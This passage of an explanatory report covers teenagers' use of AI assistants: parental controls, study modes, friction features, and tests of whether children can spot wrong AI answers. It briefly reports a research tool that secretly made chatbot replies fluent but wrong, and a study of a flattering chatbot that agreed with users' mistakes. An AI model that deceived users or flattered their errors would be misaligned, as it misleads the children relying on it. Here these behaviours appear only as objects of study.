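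Courts can also change products. PBS News' *With time limits and stronger age checks, Meta's new rules for kids* (2026) reports that Meta agreed in August 2026 to an $18 billion settlement with 48 US states. Under-18s will be limited to two hours a day on Instagram and Facebook, with no access between midnight and 6 a.m. Meta (2026) says teenagers can't turn these limits off. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that a parent can allow more than two hours, and that new features will arrive within six months and changes to age verification within a year.

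### Who should carry the burden

In *Why teens deserve access to safe AI*, OpenAI argues that teenagers should have access to AI because they will need it as adults. It compares banning AI until 18 to keeping an earlier generation off the internet, and says a ban would leave teenagers less prepared. In its view, protections would cover the risks, and controls would let each family adjust those protections.

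A 17-year-old who has never used an AI assistant has had no chance to learn when to doubt one, but access doesn't guarantee that a teenager will learn this. OpenAI reports that nearly nine in ten teenagers on ChatGPT use it in a given week for learning, information, skill-building or productivity. That figure covers only what they use it for, so it would include a student who copies every answer.

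Critics reply that controls shift work from the company to parents, who have less time and know less about the product. Parents have to find the settings, persuade a teenager to accept an invitation, repeat the process for every app and notice when something changes. Children whose parents can't or won't do this get no benefit from the controls, and they may include some of those who most need help. Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026, complaining of "no parental oversight". That was wrong as a description of the product, which had offered parental controls for nine months, but accurate for teenagers whose parents had never linked an account.

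The critics' argument is strongest for dangers that hardly depend on a family's values. Parents should not have to change a setting to stop a chatbot from encouraging self-harm. Companies have partly accepted this by protecting teenagers by default and blocking their access to AI characters. When OpenAI launched its parental controls, Robbie Torney of Common Sense Media welcomed them as a good starting point but said they were only one part of the solution, alongside family rules and continuing conversation.

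The argument is weaker for choices on which sensible families differ, such as whether a 15-year-old may use voice mode or talk to an assistant at eleven at night. A company that made all these choices itself would treat a careful 17-year-old like a 13-year-old. But giving parents more power doesn't always protect the child more, because some parents' wishes conflict with the child's interests, for example when a teenager wants information about sexuality that the parent would forbid.

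The Meta settlement divides responsibility reasonably between the company and parents. The limit applies by default, and parents who disagree with it can relax it. The same arrangement could work for an AI assistant's content settings and late-night use, provided the company can recognise which users are children. Parents would still have to teach their children how to judge an answer, because a default setting can't do that.

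Companies could resolve part of the dispute by publishing how many teenage accounts they believe they have, how many have a linked parent, and how many of those parents have ever changed a setting. A company can't treat controls as its main protection if only 2% of its teenage users have a linked parent, but its case for doing so is much stronger if half of them do.

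## Product features that make a child think before accepting an answer

A default setting can slow a child down before an answer goes into the homework, though it can't replace a parent's teaching. An assistant can hold the answer back, ask for the child's own attempt first, or show where a claim came from. Designers call such obstacles friction. The table lists these and some gentler features as of early December 2026, along with two that are only proposals.

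| Feature | Does it exist? | Evidence from children | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guiding questions in place of answers | Yes, in ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude | Trials in maths, from age 13 | The child talks it round or uses another chatbot |
| The child's own answer first | Partly, within study modes | Almost none | The child types anything to get past it |
| Stated uncertainty | Irregularly | Very little | The doubt falls on the wrong answers |
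| Visible sources | Yes, mainly in answers from web searches | Little, mostly children's own opinions | The child doesn't open them |
| Two answers side by side | In a research tool for children | Children used it, but nobody measured its effect | Both answers contain the same mistake |
| Cues that the assistant is a machine | Yes | One experiment, ages 11 to 15 | The child likes it less but believes it just as much |
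| Limits on flattery and emotional language | Partly | The same experiment, for emotional language | Praise for weak work gets through |
| Break reminders | Yes | No results from OpenAI | The child dismisses them |
| A question to take to a parent | Proposal | None | It becomes nagging |
| A summary the child edits before sharing | Proposal | None | A parent demands the full version |

### Guidance in place of answers

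OpenAI's *New tools for understanding AI and learning outcomes* (2026) explains that ChatGPT's Study Mode is the ordinary model with extra written instructions. The instructions are to ask guiding questions, work in steps and check that the student has understood. ChatGPT for Teens adds two features. Homework reminders point a teenager to Study Mode when the software detects a possible attempt to skip the work. Study Hours turn the mode on by default at times the teenager or a parent chooses. Google's equivalent is Guided Learning in Gemini, and Anthropic's is Learning Mode in Claude.

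A chatbot can stop following instructions like these when a student presses it for the answer. *TeachLM* (2025) tested all three modes by hand and found that ChatGPT still gave away answers with little prompting. All three also began teaching after asking almost nothing about what the student already knew. The companies have updated their models since then, so this behavior may have changed.

Another problem with a homework reminder is that the system has to infer a child's purpose from a few lines of text. A 14-year-old who pastes in an essay question may want the essay written, or may only want to know what "to what extent" means. OpenAI gives no figures on how often the system gets this wrong or whether the reminder changes what teenagers learn.

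The best reason to withhold answers is still the Turkish experiment that Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024) reported in *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*. Students who had practised maths with an ordinary chatbot did 17% worse on a later unaided exam. A tutor version that gave hints largely removed that loss but, according to KQED's *Kids who use ChatGPT as a study assistant do worse on tests*, produced no gain. Both versions ran on GPT-4. The students practised over four 90-minute sessions in autumn 2023, according to PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*.

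Current assistants make far fewer mistakes in school maths than GPT-4, which is now an old model, so copying from one would raise practice marks more and might do more harm afterwards. According to Knowledge at Wharton, the tutor version differed from the ordinary one by including input from teachers as well as giving hints, so withholding the answer may not be the only reason it did better.

Newer trials have found gains. Google and Eedi tested a maths tutor in British classrooms (*AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students*, 2025). Google's *Teaching with Gemini* (2026) reports a trial of Guided Learning in Sierra Leone, and OpenAI ran a trial of Study Mode.

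| Trial | Students | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK classrooms | 165, aged 13 to 15 | Human tutors, or hints written in advance | 66.2% solved the first problem on the next topic, against 60.7% with human tutors and 56.2% with hints |
| Sierra Leone classrooms | 1,763, aged 13 or older | Usual maths lessons | A gain of 0.258 standard deviations, enough to move a student from the 50th to the 60th percentile |
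| OpenAI's Study Mode | Over 300 college students | Google Search and YouTube, without AI summaries | About 15% higher in microeconomics, no clear difference in neuroscience |

None of these trials included a group that used an ordinary chatbot, so they are evidence that a guiding assistant can help students learn, but not that it helps them more than one that simply answers.

Adults also did a lot of the work in the two school trials, and a child using an assistant alone at home does not have that help. In Britain, human tutors checked every message before it reached a student and could rewrite it. The advantage of this arrangement over human tutors alone was uncertain, with a plausible range from 1.4 points worse to 12.4 points better. In Sierra Leone, teachers planned the lessons, put students in pairs and led a discussion afterwards.

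The students in Sierra Leone who started with stronger maths gained more. If the relationship is linear, a student who started one standard deviation above average gained about 0.45 standard deviations, compared with about 0.06 for a student who started one standard deviation below. Guiding questions may therefore be least useful to children who can't yet answer them.

*Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (2026) also reports better learning, but only some of its AI tutors withheld the final answer. Others explained concepts or gave worked solutions on request. Larger tests are under way. In March 2026, OpenAI described a study of learning with AI among nearly 20,000 Estonian students aged 16 to 18. *Rapid Evaluation of the Impact of Gemini Guided Learning* (Khawar, Roman Munoz and Valdes Aspillaga, 2026) registers a trial on science scores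 in Indian junior schools.

### Asking for the child's answer first

An assistant could withhold its answer until the child has typed one. Researchers call this a cognitive forcing function, a step that makes people think before they can accept a machine's advice. A child who has typed "1815" and then sees the assistant's "1851" has a reason to check which is right, whereas a child who has typed nothing would probably just copy the assistant's answer.

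*AI Watchdog* (2026) reviews earlier experiments in which committing to a judgment before seeing the advice, or waiting for the advice, reduced overreliance more dependably than explanations did. But three such steps failed in an experiment where 373 people judged the risk of violence by psychiatric patients. They failed particularly with people who don't enjoy effortful thinking, so they may not help children who are tired when they do their homework.

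A first answer also helps only if the child has some confidence in it. A child who guesses the date of a battle will probably drop the guess as soon as the AI gives a different one. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) found that an AI's advice reversed people's beliefs 89% of the time when they started out unsure and 44% of the time when they started out confident, though the comparison is rough because the figures come from two separate experiments. In another experiment, people followed the AI in 83% of first trials.

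Asking for a reason may work better than asking for a guess. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) gave 214 people writing tasks in which an AI first set out its plan. Some had to identify the plan's assumptions, some had to say what would happen if a step changed, and some did both. Identifying assumptions reduced overreliance the most and added no mental load. Doing both was no better and may have been worse. Yet participants thought imagining a changed step was more helpful, so a company that relied on user ratings would have chosen the less effective feature.

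The nearest evidence from children is *An exploratory behavioral and electroencephalographic study of artificial intelligence-assisted learning modes* (2026), in which high school students used AI as a tutor, a collaborator or a solver. When the AI acted as a solver, students did less on their own before turning to it. They did the most active thinking with the tutor, but also showed the most signs of stress. The study didn't isolate the effect of answering first.

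In an example from OpenAI's announcement of ChatGPT for Teens, ChatGPT asks how a teenager wants to approach an algebra problem. This comes close to asking for the teenager's own answer first, although a teenager can reply "idk". A better version would keep the child's attempt on the screen beside the assistant's answer, as the sheet of paper does in the family checking routine, so the child could see what had changed.

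### Saying when it isn't sure

Assistants don't reliably express doubt when they are likely to be wrong, so a child can't depend on such signals to know which answers to check. In *Wrong with Confidence*, Sadi, Tasin and colleagues (2026) put 142 factual questions to five models with freely downloadable weights, once in full and once with a key detail missing. The models used hedges such as "I think" or "might" in only 24.7% of their wrong answers, compared with 11.1% of their right ones.

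A child who accepted every answer without a hedge and rejected every hedged answer would accept 88.9% of the right answers and 75.3% of the wrong ones. On the discernment measure where Cleo scored 37.5 points, this child would score 13.6. The leading assistants may do better than these five models, and half of the questions were deliberately incomplete, but a child relying on hedges would have the same problem.

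People can catch many more of an AI's mistakes when it expresses doubt in the right places. In *Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration* (Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley, 2026), 210 people judged moves in a puzzle where an AI had to pick the piece that a human partner described. With the AI's usual messages, they accepted 78% of the wrong moves and couldn't tell right moves from wrong ones. When the messages described the chosen piece precisely and expressed doubt about wrong moves, people accepted only 36% of the wrong moves and still accepted 74% of the right ones.

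The researchers knew which moves were wrong and had placed those doubts themselves. When they used the model's own estimate of its uncertainty instead, the hedges could do more harm than good. Poelitz and colleagues also cite earlier work in which "I'm not sure" made people accept fewer answers without making them more accurate. Children who heard it constantly might start rejecting everything, as Ben did.

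A chatbot can express doubt more usefully by asking a clarifying question, because the child then has to say what they mean. Most of the parents Driscoll, Chen and colleagues interviewed wanted chatbots to do this. When a question lacked a key detail, the models in Sadi and colleagues' study asked about it only a third of the time. The models in the puzzle study asked even less often, on 3.5% to 16.7% of instructions.

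Evidence on children is indirect. Ozturk and colleagues cite a study in which learners using a chatbot adopted fewer wrong answers when it expressed uncertainty. In *You Seem Certain but You Were Wrong Before*, preschoolers chose between a confident and a hesitant person. Without other information, they followed the confident one 59% of the time. When they had already seen that person make mistakes, this fell to about 40%. So even young children can weigh a record of mistakes against a confident manner, at least with people, but they seldom find out which of an assistant's earlier answers were wrong.

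### Sources and second opinions

An explanation can make it harder for a child to judge an AI's answer, while links to sources may help. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, gave 308 people difficult questions along with an AI's answers, some right and some wrong. Adding an explanation made people rely more on both right and wrong answers. Adding links to sources made them rely more on right answers and less on wrong ones.

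Links help only if people use them, and Kim and colleagues mention an earlier study in which people rarely clicked on any. In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Responses* (2025), people who checked a citation trusted the answer less, perhaps because they already had doubts. When they checked random citations, they trusted the answer no more than an answer without citations.

*AI Watchdog* describes five studies with 731 people in which explanations reduced overreliance only when checking took less effort than doing the task alone. A link to a 40-page report doesn't make checking easy enough for an 11-year-old. An assistant could instead quote the sentence it relies on, ideally from a page written for children, and let the child decide whether it supports the claim. OpenAI says ChatGPT's starter prompts for teenagers include one for checking evidence, but a teenager has to choose it.

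The chatbot-building tool that Ozturk and colleagues made for children can send the same question to two models and show their answers side by side. It can also send a reply to a separate model that reviews each claim. Each answer has a bar beside it that shows the model's confidence from 0 to 100. A separate setting controls how confident the chatbot sounds, so a child could see a confident-sounding answer next to a low score. The researchers studied how children designed chatbots, so the results don't show whether any of these features improved the children's judgment.

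Comparing answers might help children, since people in Kim and colleagues' experiment relied less on wrong answers whose explanations contradicted themselves. If two answers to the same question disagree, the child knows that something needs checking, though not which answer to believe. Two models may also agree because they learned the same mistake, so a child should accept an answer on the basis of agreement alone only when little depends on it.

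### Machine cues, flattery and breaks

ChatGPT for Teens identifies itself as AI throughout. OpenAI also forbids it to use romantic language, encourage emotional dependence, or suggest that it has feelings. The best evidence on such rules comes from *I am here for you* (Kim, Xie and Yang, 2025), an experiment in which 284 pairs of parents and children aged 11 to 15 read two conversations about a student whose group had ignored their ideas. In one, the chatbot said it cared and would always be there. In the other, it said that AI has no feelings and gave similar advice in a more neutral tone.

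| Adolescents' average rating, out of 5 | Warm chatbot | Chatbot that says it is AI |
|---|---|---|
| Seems human | 4.03 | 3.30 |
| Emotional closeness | 3.62 | 2.83 |
| Trust | 3.95 | 3.64 |
| Helpfulness | 4.29 | 3.88 |

The cues lowered adolescents' closeness to the chatbot more than their trust in it. The researchers report that adolescents found the two chatbots similarly helpful, but the averages suggest that they may have found the neutral one somewhat less helpful. Adolescents more often preferred the warm chatbot, and those who did had worse relationships with family and friends and more stress and anxiety than the others. Teenagers whom a strict rule is meant to protect might therefore switch to a companion app with no such rule.

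The experiment also changed several things at once, so it can't separate the effect of reminding children that the chatbot is a machine from the effect of its cooler tone. The conversations contained no facts to check, and older children can regard a chatbot as a machine and still believe what it tells them.

Flattery is more relevant to schoolwork. *Invisible Saboteurs* (2025) compared two chatbots, one that agreed with novices' mistaken beliefs and one that corrected them. The agreeable one misled people trying to solve problems. It was also less accurate by design, because agreeing with a mistake means giving a wrong answer, so the study doesn't measure how much harm praise does by itself. OpenAI's announcement of ChatGPT for Teens lists protections against dangers such as self-harm, explicit content and emotional dependence, but it doesn't cover how ChatGPT should respond to a weak essay.

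Making a chatbot less pleasant isn't enough to improve judgment. *The Decision to Verify* (2026) examined warmth and found that people who trusted the chatbot more were more accurate when it was right and less accurate when it was wrong. A feature that lowers trust in all its answers would lead users to accept fewer wrong answers but also to reject more correct ones.

Break reminders have the least to do with judgment. In July 2026, OpenAI made them more frequent for teenagers who spend a long time in ChatGPT, but it reports no results. A reminder might interrupt a conversation that has drifted for an hour, but it comes too late to stop a child from copying a wrong date in the first two minutes. *Who Does What?* (2026) mentions alert fatigue among physicians, and a child can also learn to close a familiar pop-up quickly. Another proposal is to make the break more useful by leaving the child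 with one problem to try before coming back.

### Friction and the plainer tool next door

Features that make people think tend to annoy them. Ghosh and colleagues describe an experiment by Buçinca and colleagues in which the steps that best reduced overreliance were often those people found most frustrating or cumbersome. In *Exploring Conversational Design Choices in LLMs for Pedagogical Purposes* (2025), instructors more often credited learning to a chatbot that asked questions than to one that gave long answers, but one of them said, "I just want it to give me the solution."

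Eastwood, Denny and colleagues (2026), in *Guardrails or Roadblocks?*, tested how well students tolerate AI tutors that make them work out the answer themselves. They assigned 132 students in a beginners' programming course to one of four tutors, all of which withheld complete solutions. Two tutors guided students only through questions, and two gave short explanations. One tutor of each kind could see the task and the student's code.

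Students gave the lowest rating for help with the tasks to the tutor that had access to their code but only asked questions (3.53 out of 5, against 4.12 to 4.27 for the others). Perhaps students find it especially irritating when a tutor has access to their code but doesn't point out the mistake. In that group, 23% used another chatbot, compared with 9% to 15% in the others, though with only 30 students the difference could be due to chance. Short explanations look like the better compromise, since they also didn't give students the finished solution.

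Students can avoid a tutor's questions without leaving the conversation. *Rethinking Scaffolding in LLM Tutors* (Neagu, Wong and colleagues, 2026) analysed 9,490 tutoring conversations. In datasets made to test or train AI tutors, students mostly answered the tutor's questions. In real use, mostly at universities, they often ignored the questions and asked for what they wanted. Unlike ignoring a human tutor, ignoring a chatbot has no social consequences. In Sierra Leone, by contrast, only 5% of conversations were mainly attempts to get answers, probably because a teacher was in the room.

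Some students have good reasons to skip the questions, as Neagu and colleagues argue. A student who understands the method and wants to check one step doesn't need a lesson. In the British trial, 44% of the human tutors' edits adjusted the pace, often because the AI kept asking why after a student had got the answer. One tutor imitated the typical reaction with "Can I go now?" A company could reduce this irritation by ending the questions once the child has explained a step correctly.

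A tutor with these features can still reduce the average harm if some children stop using it. Suppose 100 students have a tutor that leaves their exam marks unchanged, and 23 abandon it for an ordinary chatbot that lowers theirs by 17%, as in Turkey. The average loss is about 4%, compared with 17% if all 100 had used the chatbot. But the 23 may be the students most inclined to copy, and the tutor would not protect them. *Examining Variation in How Guided AI Tutors Resolve Student Impasses* (2026) cites a survey of college students in science and technology in which 46% used AI as a shortcut to answers, which suggests how large the group inclined to copy could be.

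### Whether a forced mode teaches judgment

Study Mode is worth using because it gives a child practice in solving problems, and a child who can solve a problem is better able to notice a wrong solution. But because it withholds the answer, the child doesn't practise deciding whether to accept one. In the British trial, the AI tutor made only five factual errors in 3,617 draft messages, and human tutors reviewed the drafts before students saw them. That is excellent for learning maths, but it gives students no useful practice in doubting an assistant. The exam in the Turkish experiment tested maths, so it doesn't show whether the tutor group became better judges of AI.

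A mode that a parent locks on also takes away the child's decision about when to ask for help. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (Contractor and Reyes, 2026), undergraduates studied an unfamiliar topic and wrote an essay with or without ordinary AI. Those with AI decided when to use it. They scored higher on a test taken without AI, and a smaller gain remained a week later. The gain lasted among students who had used the AI as a tutor and faded among those who had let it write for them.

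An ordinary chatbot doesn't always harm learning, and some students use one well without a special mode. Those students chose how to use it, so they may have been more diligent to begin with. A 12-year-old is less likely than an undergraduate to make that choice well.

Children may have to learn critical thinking partly outside the product. OpenAI's *Better answers, broader thinking* (2026) describes an experiment with more than 1,000 first-year students at Bocconi University. Access to ChatGPT raised marks on a business assignment by almost a full point out of five. Training in cause and effect, unrelated to AI, didn't raise marks, but students who received it explained more clearly when their ideas might fail and, as a group, produced a wider range of ideas. Students who had both the training and ChatGPT showed both benefits. The experiment didn't test whether students got better at rejecting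 wrong answers.

A product could give children that practice by planting mistakes in its answers. The tool by Ozturk and colleagues secretly did something similar. When a student gave a chatbot vague instructions, the tool rewrote the reply to be wrong but still fluent, and it kept doing so until the student improved the instructions. An open version would be better for home use. After a study session, the assistant could announce a round of true and altered answers, like the ones a parent can print out, and reveal every change at the end so that the child isn't left believing a false answer.

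A family could also require Study Mode less as the child gets older. Having it on by default suits the rule suggested for a 12-year-old, who may have hints but not finished text. At 16, the teenager could choose the Study Hours and switch the mode off outside them. If their test marks then hold up, the family has little reason to require it.

### Features that could start a conversation at home

The features so far involve only the child and the assistant. Unless something looks wrong, existing products do little to involve parents beyond offering conversation guides and, in Meta's case, linking a list of topics to questions for parents. The following are proposals, and nobody appears to have tested them with families.

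An assistant could sometimes end an answer with a question for the child to ask someone else. After explaining why people emigrated in the 1960s, it might suggest asking a grandparent what they remember. After listing arguments for and against school uniforms, it might ask which argument the child's mother would find weakest. The child could dismiss the suggestion and still get the answer, and would know that the assistant sends nothing to the parent.

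The suggestion would have to appear rarely, perhaps once or twice a week, and only when another person has something to add. It should say "someone you trust" when the subject is private, because some children can't safely raise such subjects at home.

The second proposal is a weekly summary that the child edits before a parent sees it. Suppose the assistant drafts, "You asked about volcanoes, a rash, and whether Maya is still your friend." The child deletes the mentions of the rash and Maya, and adds, "It said Vesuvius was extinct and I found out it isn't." The parent now has something to ask about, and the child has had to remember an answer that needed correcting. Blank lines for "something I didn't believe" and "something I checked and it was right" would encourage the child both to question answers and to accept those that prove correct.

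Stattin and Kerr found that parents learn most from what teenagers choose to tell them. This gives some support to this design, but it doesn't show that a button would make teenagers share more. The summary would be no use for safety, since a child in trouble could delete any mention of it. It would also fail if a parent insisted on reading the first draft, so the product shouldn't keep that draft or show the parent how much the child removed.

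Software could also run the first part of the family checking routine. A parent and child would each type an answer on their own phone, and the assistant would show their answers and its own only when both had finished. If the child's answer differed from the other two, the assistant would ask the child to defend it before anyone looked anything up. This would need little more than a group chat with a delay, and a parent who is willing to be wrong in front of the child.

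## Testing whether oversight improves a child's judgment

There is very little evidence so far on whether any of these routines work. *Family-school autonomy support for children's responsible use of generative artificial intelligence* draws on 46 studies with original data. Only eight included anyone under 18, four measured something a family did, and two were experiments. Berkane and colleagues knew of only one study that had applied parental mediation theory to generative AI in families, the interviews with 12 families who shared a ChatGPT account. No survey or longitudinal study appears to have separated active from restrictive mediation and then measured how much children trust or check an assistant's answers.

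### Surveys of parenting and trust in AI

The closest survey is about parenting in general. *Emotional Intelligence and Adolescents' Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Piombo, La Grutta and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 170 adolescents aged 13 to 17 and 175 parents in southern Italy. It distinguished authoritative parents, who are warm, explain things and set boundaries, from authoritarian parents, who control rigidly and discuss little. It also measured how involved parents were in their child's internet use, and people's emotional intelligence, meaning how well they think they understand and manage emotions. The table shows how each measure correlated with trust in AI. Correlations smaller than .14 were not statistically significant.

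| Statement about AI | Authoritarian parenting | Parental involvement online | Emotional intelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| My data are safe with it | .00 | +.21 | −.02 |
| It can give better advice than my family | +.30 | +.25 | −.14 |
| It can give better advice than my friends | +.30 | +.30 | −.15 |
| Its information is truthful and accurate | +.19 | +.22 | −.08 |
| It does some tasks better than humans | +.13 | +.19 | −.18 |

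Authoritative parenting had no significant correlation with any of the five statements, although the paper's abstract links it with lower trust.

The fourth statement comes closest to overtrust, and authoritarian parenting accounts for less than 4% of the variation in answers to it. But even this statement doesn't measure overtrust, because an assistant's information usually is accurate. Authoritarian parenting has stronger links with the answers about advice, but a teenager with a harsh parent may be right to prefer ChatGPT's advice.

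It is also unclear whose trust in AI these correlations measure, and some may measure the parents' own. Piombo and colleagues write that parents reported on parenting and adolescents reported on trust, but the researchers could match only 47 adolescents to a parent. With 47 pairs, a correlation of .30 would have a 95% confidence interval from about .01 to .54. The published interval is .15 to .42, as expected from a sample of about 170 people. The intervals in the other two columns fit a sample of about 345, which is the full sample including parents.

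The team used a statistical method to sort the adolescents in the 47 matched pairs into "balanced" and "at-risk" users. The at-risk group rated AI's accuracy at 3.38 out of 5, compared with 2.20 in the balanced group. But the team sorted them partly by trust, so the groups were likely to differ on it. Parents of the balanced users were slightly more involved online, which is the opposite of what a reader would expect from the table.

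Jazdauskas (2026), in *Family-Based Regulation Practices of Children's Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence*, asked 189 Lithuanian parents of children aged 6 to 18 about their rules for generative AI. Only 10% had clear rules, 29% had general or informal ones, 37% had none and 23% had never thought about it. Children in families with informal rules were much more likely to use AI than those in families with clear rules (odds ratio 7.61). If half the children with clear rules used AI, this ratio would mean that about 88% of those with informal rules did.

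Clear rules probably did little to keep children away from AI. Only about 19 families had them, so the estimate is very uncertain, with a confidence interval from 2.14 to 29.25. Families with no rules did not differ significantly from families with clear ones, which would be odd if the rules worked. The analysis also left out the child's age, and many of the clear rules may have been bans for young children who wouldn't have used AI anyway.

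Parents whose children didn't use AI also rated themselves as better at understanding and managing children's AI use (73 out of 100, against 62 for parents whose children did use it). They may have felt more competent because they had no AI use to manage.

The survey measured whether children used AI, not whether they trusted or checked it, and it relied on parents' knowledge of that use. *Parents' Perceptions About the Use of Generative AI Systems by Adolescents* surveyed 159 parents in 19 countries and found that most were unaware of how their children used AI. According to Jazdauskas's account of that paper, about 40% admitted they didn't keep track, yet almost half believed their child kept them informed.

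Surveys of dependence on AI have mostly looked at other parts of family life. *Addicted, attached, or just delegating*, a review of research on problematic AI use, includes a study of whether being ignored by parents and friends who are on their phones contributes to young people's dependence on AI. *Anxiety, emotional abuse, and physical activity as correlates of AI-related affective dependence* found that adolescents who reported more emotional abuse also reported stronger dependence on AI.

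As with the surveys on television and the internet, it's unclear what causes what. Harsh parents may drive teenagers to ask a chatbot for advice, or parents may become stricter after finding out that their child confides in one.

Parents' mediation and children's judgment may also influence each other. *The Reciprocal Relationship Between Parental eHealth Literacy Mediation and Adolescents' eHealth Literacy*, a three-round survey study of online health information, describes this pattern. If the same is true of AI, some parents talk more with their child because the child is already good at judging answers.

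### Why asking children is a poor test

The easiest way to measure children's scepticism about AI is to ask them about it. *The generative AI ethics landscape as seen by Chinese middle school students* (Zhang, Wan and colleagues, 2026) asked 594 pupils aged 12 to 16 how far they agreed with statements about generative AI, for example that it could violate people's privacy. Pupils who had discussed AI with their parents agreed slightly more, by 0.16 points on a five-point scale. The researchers warn that these pupils may only have learned the "appropriate" answers.

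A trial that asked children whether they question AI would have a serious problem, because parents in one group would have spent months telling them to question it. Those children would say yes whether or not they had ever caught a mistake.

Children may also be wrong about their habits even when they describe them sincerely. Jaron Bedrosova, Dvorak and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 adolescents for *Generative artificial intelligence through the eyes of Czech children and adolescents*. Some said they verified information, while others tended to trust answers that seemed convincing. A 14-year-old who used AI for biology worksheets mentioned that it can list its sources, but that doesn't show that the student opened them.

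A better approach is to test whether children notice manipulative designs. *Children's Privacy Reasoning About Deceptive Patterns in Mobile Apps* describes a study in which nine children aged 8 to 12 used a fictional video app built by the researchers. Six scenarios contained tricks, such as a hidden button for declining to share location or a profile set to public by default. Children whose parents had explained how apps collect data often reasoned about the designs. Those who had mainly been given rules about what to avoid tended to miss the preset choices, though there were exceptions.

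A sample of nine families is too small to show whether explaining works better than setting rules. The test also included no honest screens, so it couldn't show whether a child would be just as suspicious of a harmless one.

### Twenty answers, ten of them wrong

A test of discernment needs right answers as well as wrong ones. A researcher could show a child 20 short answers from an assistant, 10 of them with a planted mistake, and ask which ones the child doubts. Three children might respond like this:

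| Child | Wrong answers doubted | Right answers doubted | Correct verdicts out of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trusting | 2 of 10 | 1 of 10 | 11 |
| Cynical | 9 of 10 | 8 of 10 | 11 |
| Discerning | 7 of 10 | 2 of 10 | 15 |

If the researcher counted only the mistakes each child caught, the cynical child would score highest. Psychologists avoid this problem with a measure called d-prime (d′), which they developed for tasks such as detecting a faint signal in noise. It compares how often a person reports a signal when there is one with how often they report one when there isn't.

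The calculation first turns each rate into a z-score, the point on a standard bell curve that has that share of the curve below it. A rate of 50% has a z-score of 0, lower rates are negative and higher rates are positive. Then it subtracts the z-score for right answers from the z-score for wrong ones:

- Trusting child: z(0.2) − z(0.1) = −0.84 − (−1.28) = 0.44
- Cynical child: z(0.9) − z(0.8) = 1.28 − 0.84 = 0.44
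- Discerning child: z(0.7) − z(0.2) = 0.52 − (−0.84) ≈ 1.37

The trusting and cynical children are equally poor at telling right answers from wrong ones, and differ only in how readily they doubt. A child who doubted right and wrong answers equally often would score 0.

The subtraction used earlier for Ana, Ben and Cleo puts these children in the same order, at 10, 10 and 50 points. The two measures differ more when a child doubts very rarely or very often. A child who doubts 15% of wrong answers and 5% of right ones has a d′ of 0.61, while a child who doubts 60% and 50% has a d′ of only 0.25, although both gaps are 10 points. The first child doubts wrong answers three times as often as right ones, so the higher score seems fair.

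A rate of 0% or 100% has no finite z-score, so the formula can't produce a score for a child who doubted nothing. The usual correction is to add 0.5 to each count of doubted answers and 1 to each total, for every child. This lowers the three scores to about 0.35, 0.35 and 1.22.

Right and wrong answers should be equally long, confident and neatly formatted, since the girls in the 2024 workshop often judged answers by appearance. The answers should also cover topics the children have studied, or the test will mostly measure which children already know the subject. Researchers should tell the children that some answers are wrong but not how many, and reveal every mistake at the end.

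Even a careful test of 20 answers provides little information about one child. The discerning child's score of 1.37 has a margin of error of about ±1.2, so it could easily be due to luck. The test works better for comparing groups, where luck mostly averages out. Mistakes are also far more common in the test than in current assistants' answers, and a child who expects them will look harder than one doing ordinary homework.

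### Working alone and choosing what to check

A child could do well on that test and still be unable to manage without the assistant. To check for this, researchers could let children practise percentages with an assistant and, a week later, give them new problems of the same kind on paper. This is how the Turkish maths experiment found a loss that did not show in the practice marks.

Another test would look at how children choose what to check, since outside a laboratory they have limited patience and nobody asks them to check every answer. Suppose a child gets 12 answers for a school project, three of them wrong, and may look up only four. A child who picked at random would find one mistake on average, and would find all three only about 2% of the time. But finding two by luck is fairly common, so each child would need several rounds.

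Some of the answers should matter more than others. For example, a wrong opening time for a museum could spoil a class trip, while a wrong nickname for its founder would hardly matter. Researchers could see whether the child chooses to check the opening time and then whether the child corrects it, since some children will find the right information and still keep the wrong answer.

### A short version for home

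A parent can turn the earlier exercise with printed answers into a small test that takes about 20 minutes:

1. Use ten answers, and change a fact in five of them. Check the other five in a textbook.
2. Ask the child to mark the ones they doubt and to say why.
3. Subtract the number of right answers doubted from the number of wrong answers doubted.
4. Let the child look up any two answers and change their verdicts.
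5. Go through all ten together.

A few days later, the child can try one problem on the same subject without the assistant.

A child who decided by tossing a coin would score 3 or more in the third step only about one time in 18. A score of 1 or 2 could easily be luck, so it's better to add up the results over a few months than to worry about a single one. It also helps if the result has no consequences for the child, because a child who might lose the phone will try to guess what the parent wants.

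### A trial with four groups

Testing whether parents can improve a child's judgment would require a randomized experiment. Researchers could recruit families with a child aged 10 to 13 who already uses an AI assistant, and randomly assign each family to one of four groups for six months.

| Group | What the parents do |
|---|---|
| Limits | Set a homework rule and an evening cut-off, and explain the reasons |
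| Talk | Discuss one of the assistant's answers for ten minutes a week, without using it |
| Joint use | Work through one question a week together with the assistant open |
| Usual practice | Carry on as before, and get all the materials afterwards |

Siblings would go into the same group. Children would take the three tests before the trial, at the end and six months later, with testers who don't know which group they were in. The researchers would name their main outcome in advance, and d′ would be the most sensible choice. Limits might well improve children's unaided work while talk improves how well they judge answers, so researchers who chose the outcome afterwards could pick whichever test came out best.

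Usual practice already includes some parental mediation. In EU Kids Online (2026), a survey of 28,465 children aged 10 to 16 in 19 countries, half said their parents talked to them about what they did online, down from 66% in 2020, while parents' reliance on technical controls was rising. The trial would therefore have to record what every family actually did, including how parents in the limits group presented their rules.

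### How many children it would take

Researchers usually plan a study to have an 80% chance of detecting a real effect and a 5% chance of finding one when none exists. These correspond to z-scores of 0.84 and 1.96, which add up to 2.80.

A survey needs about 780 children to detect a correlation of .10. This figure comes from (2.80 ÷ 0.1003)² + 3, where 0.1003 is the correlation after a standard adjustment. Piombo and colleagues' 170 adolescents were far too few to detect a link that small, and most of the links between mediation and children's behaviour in the television research were about that size or smaller.

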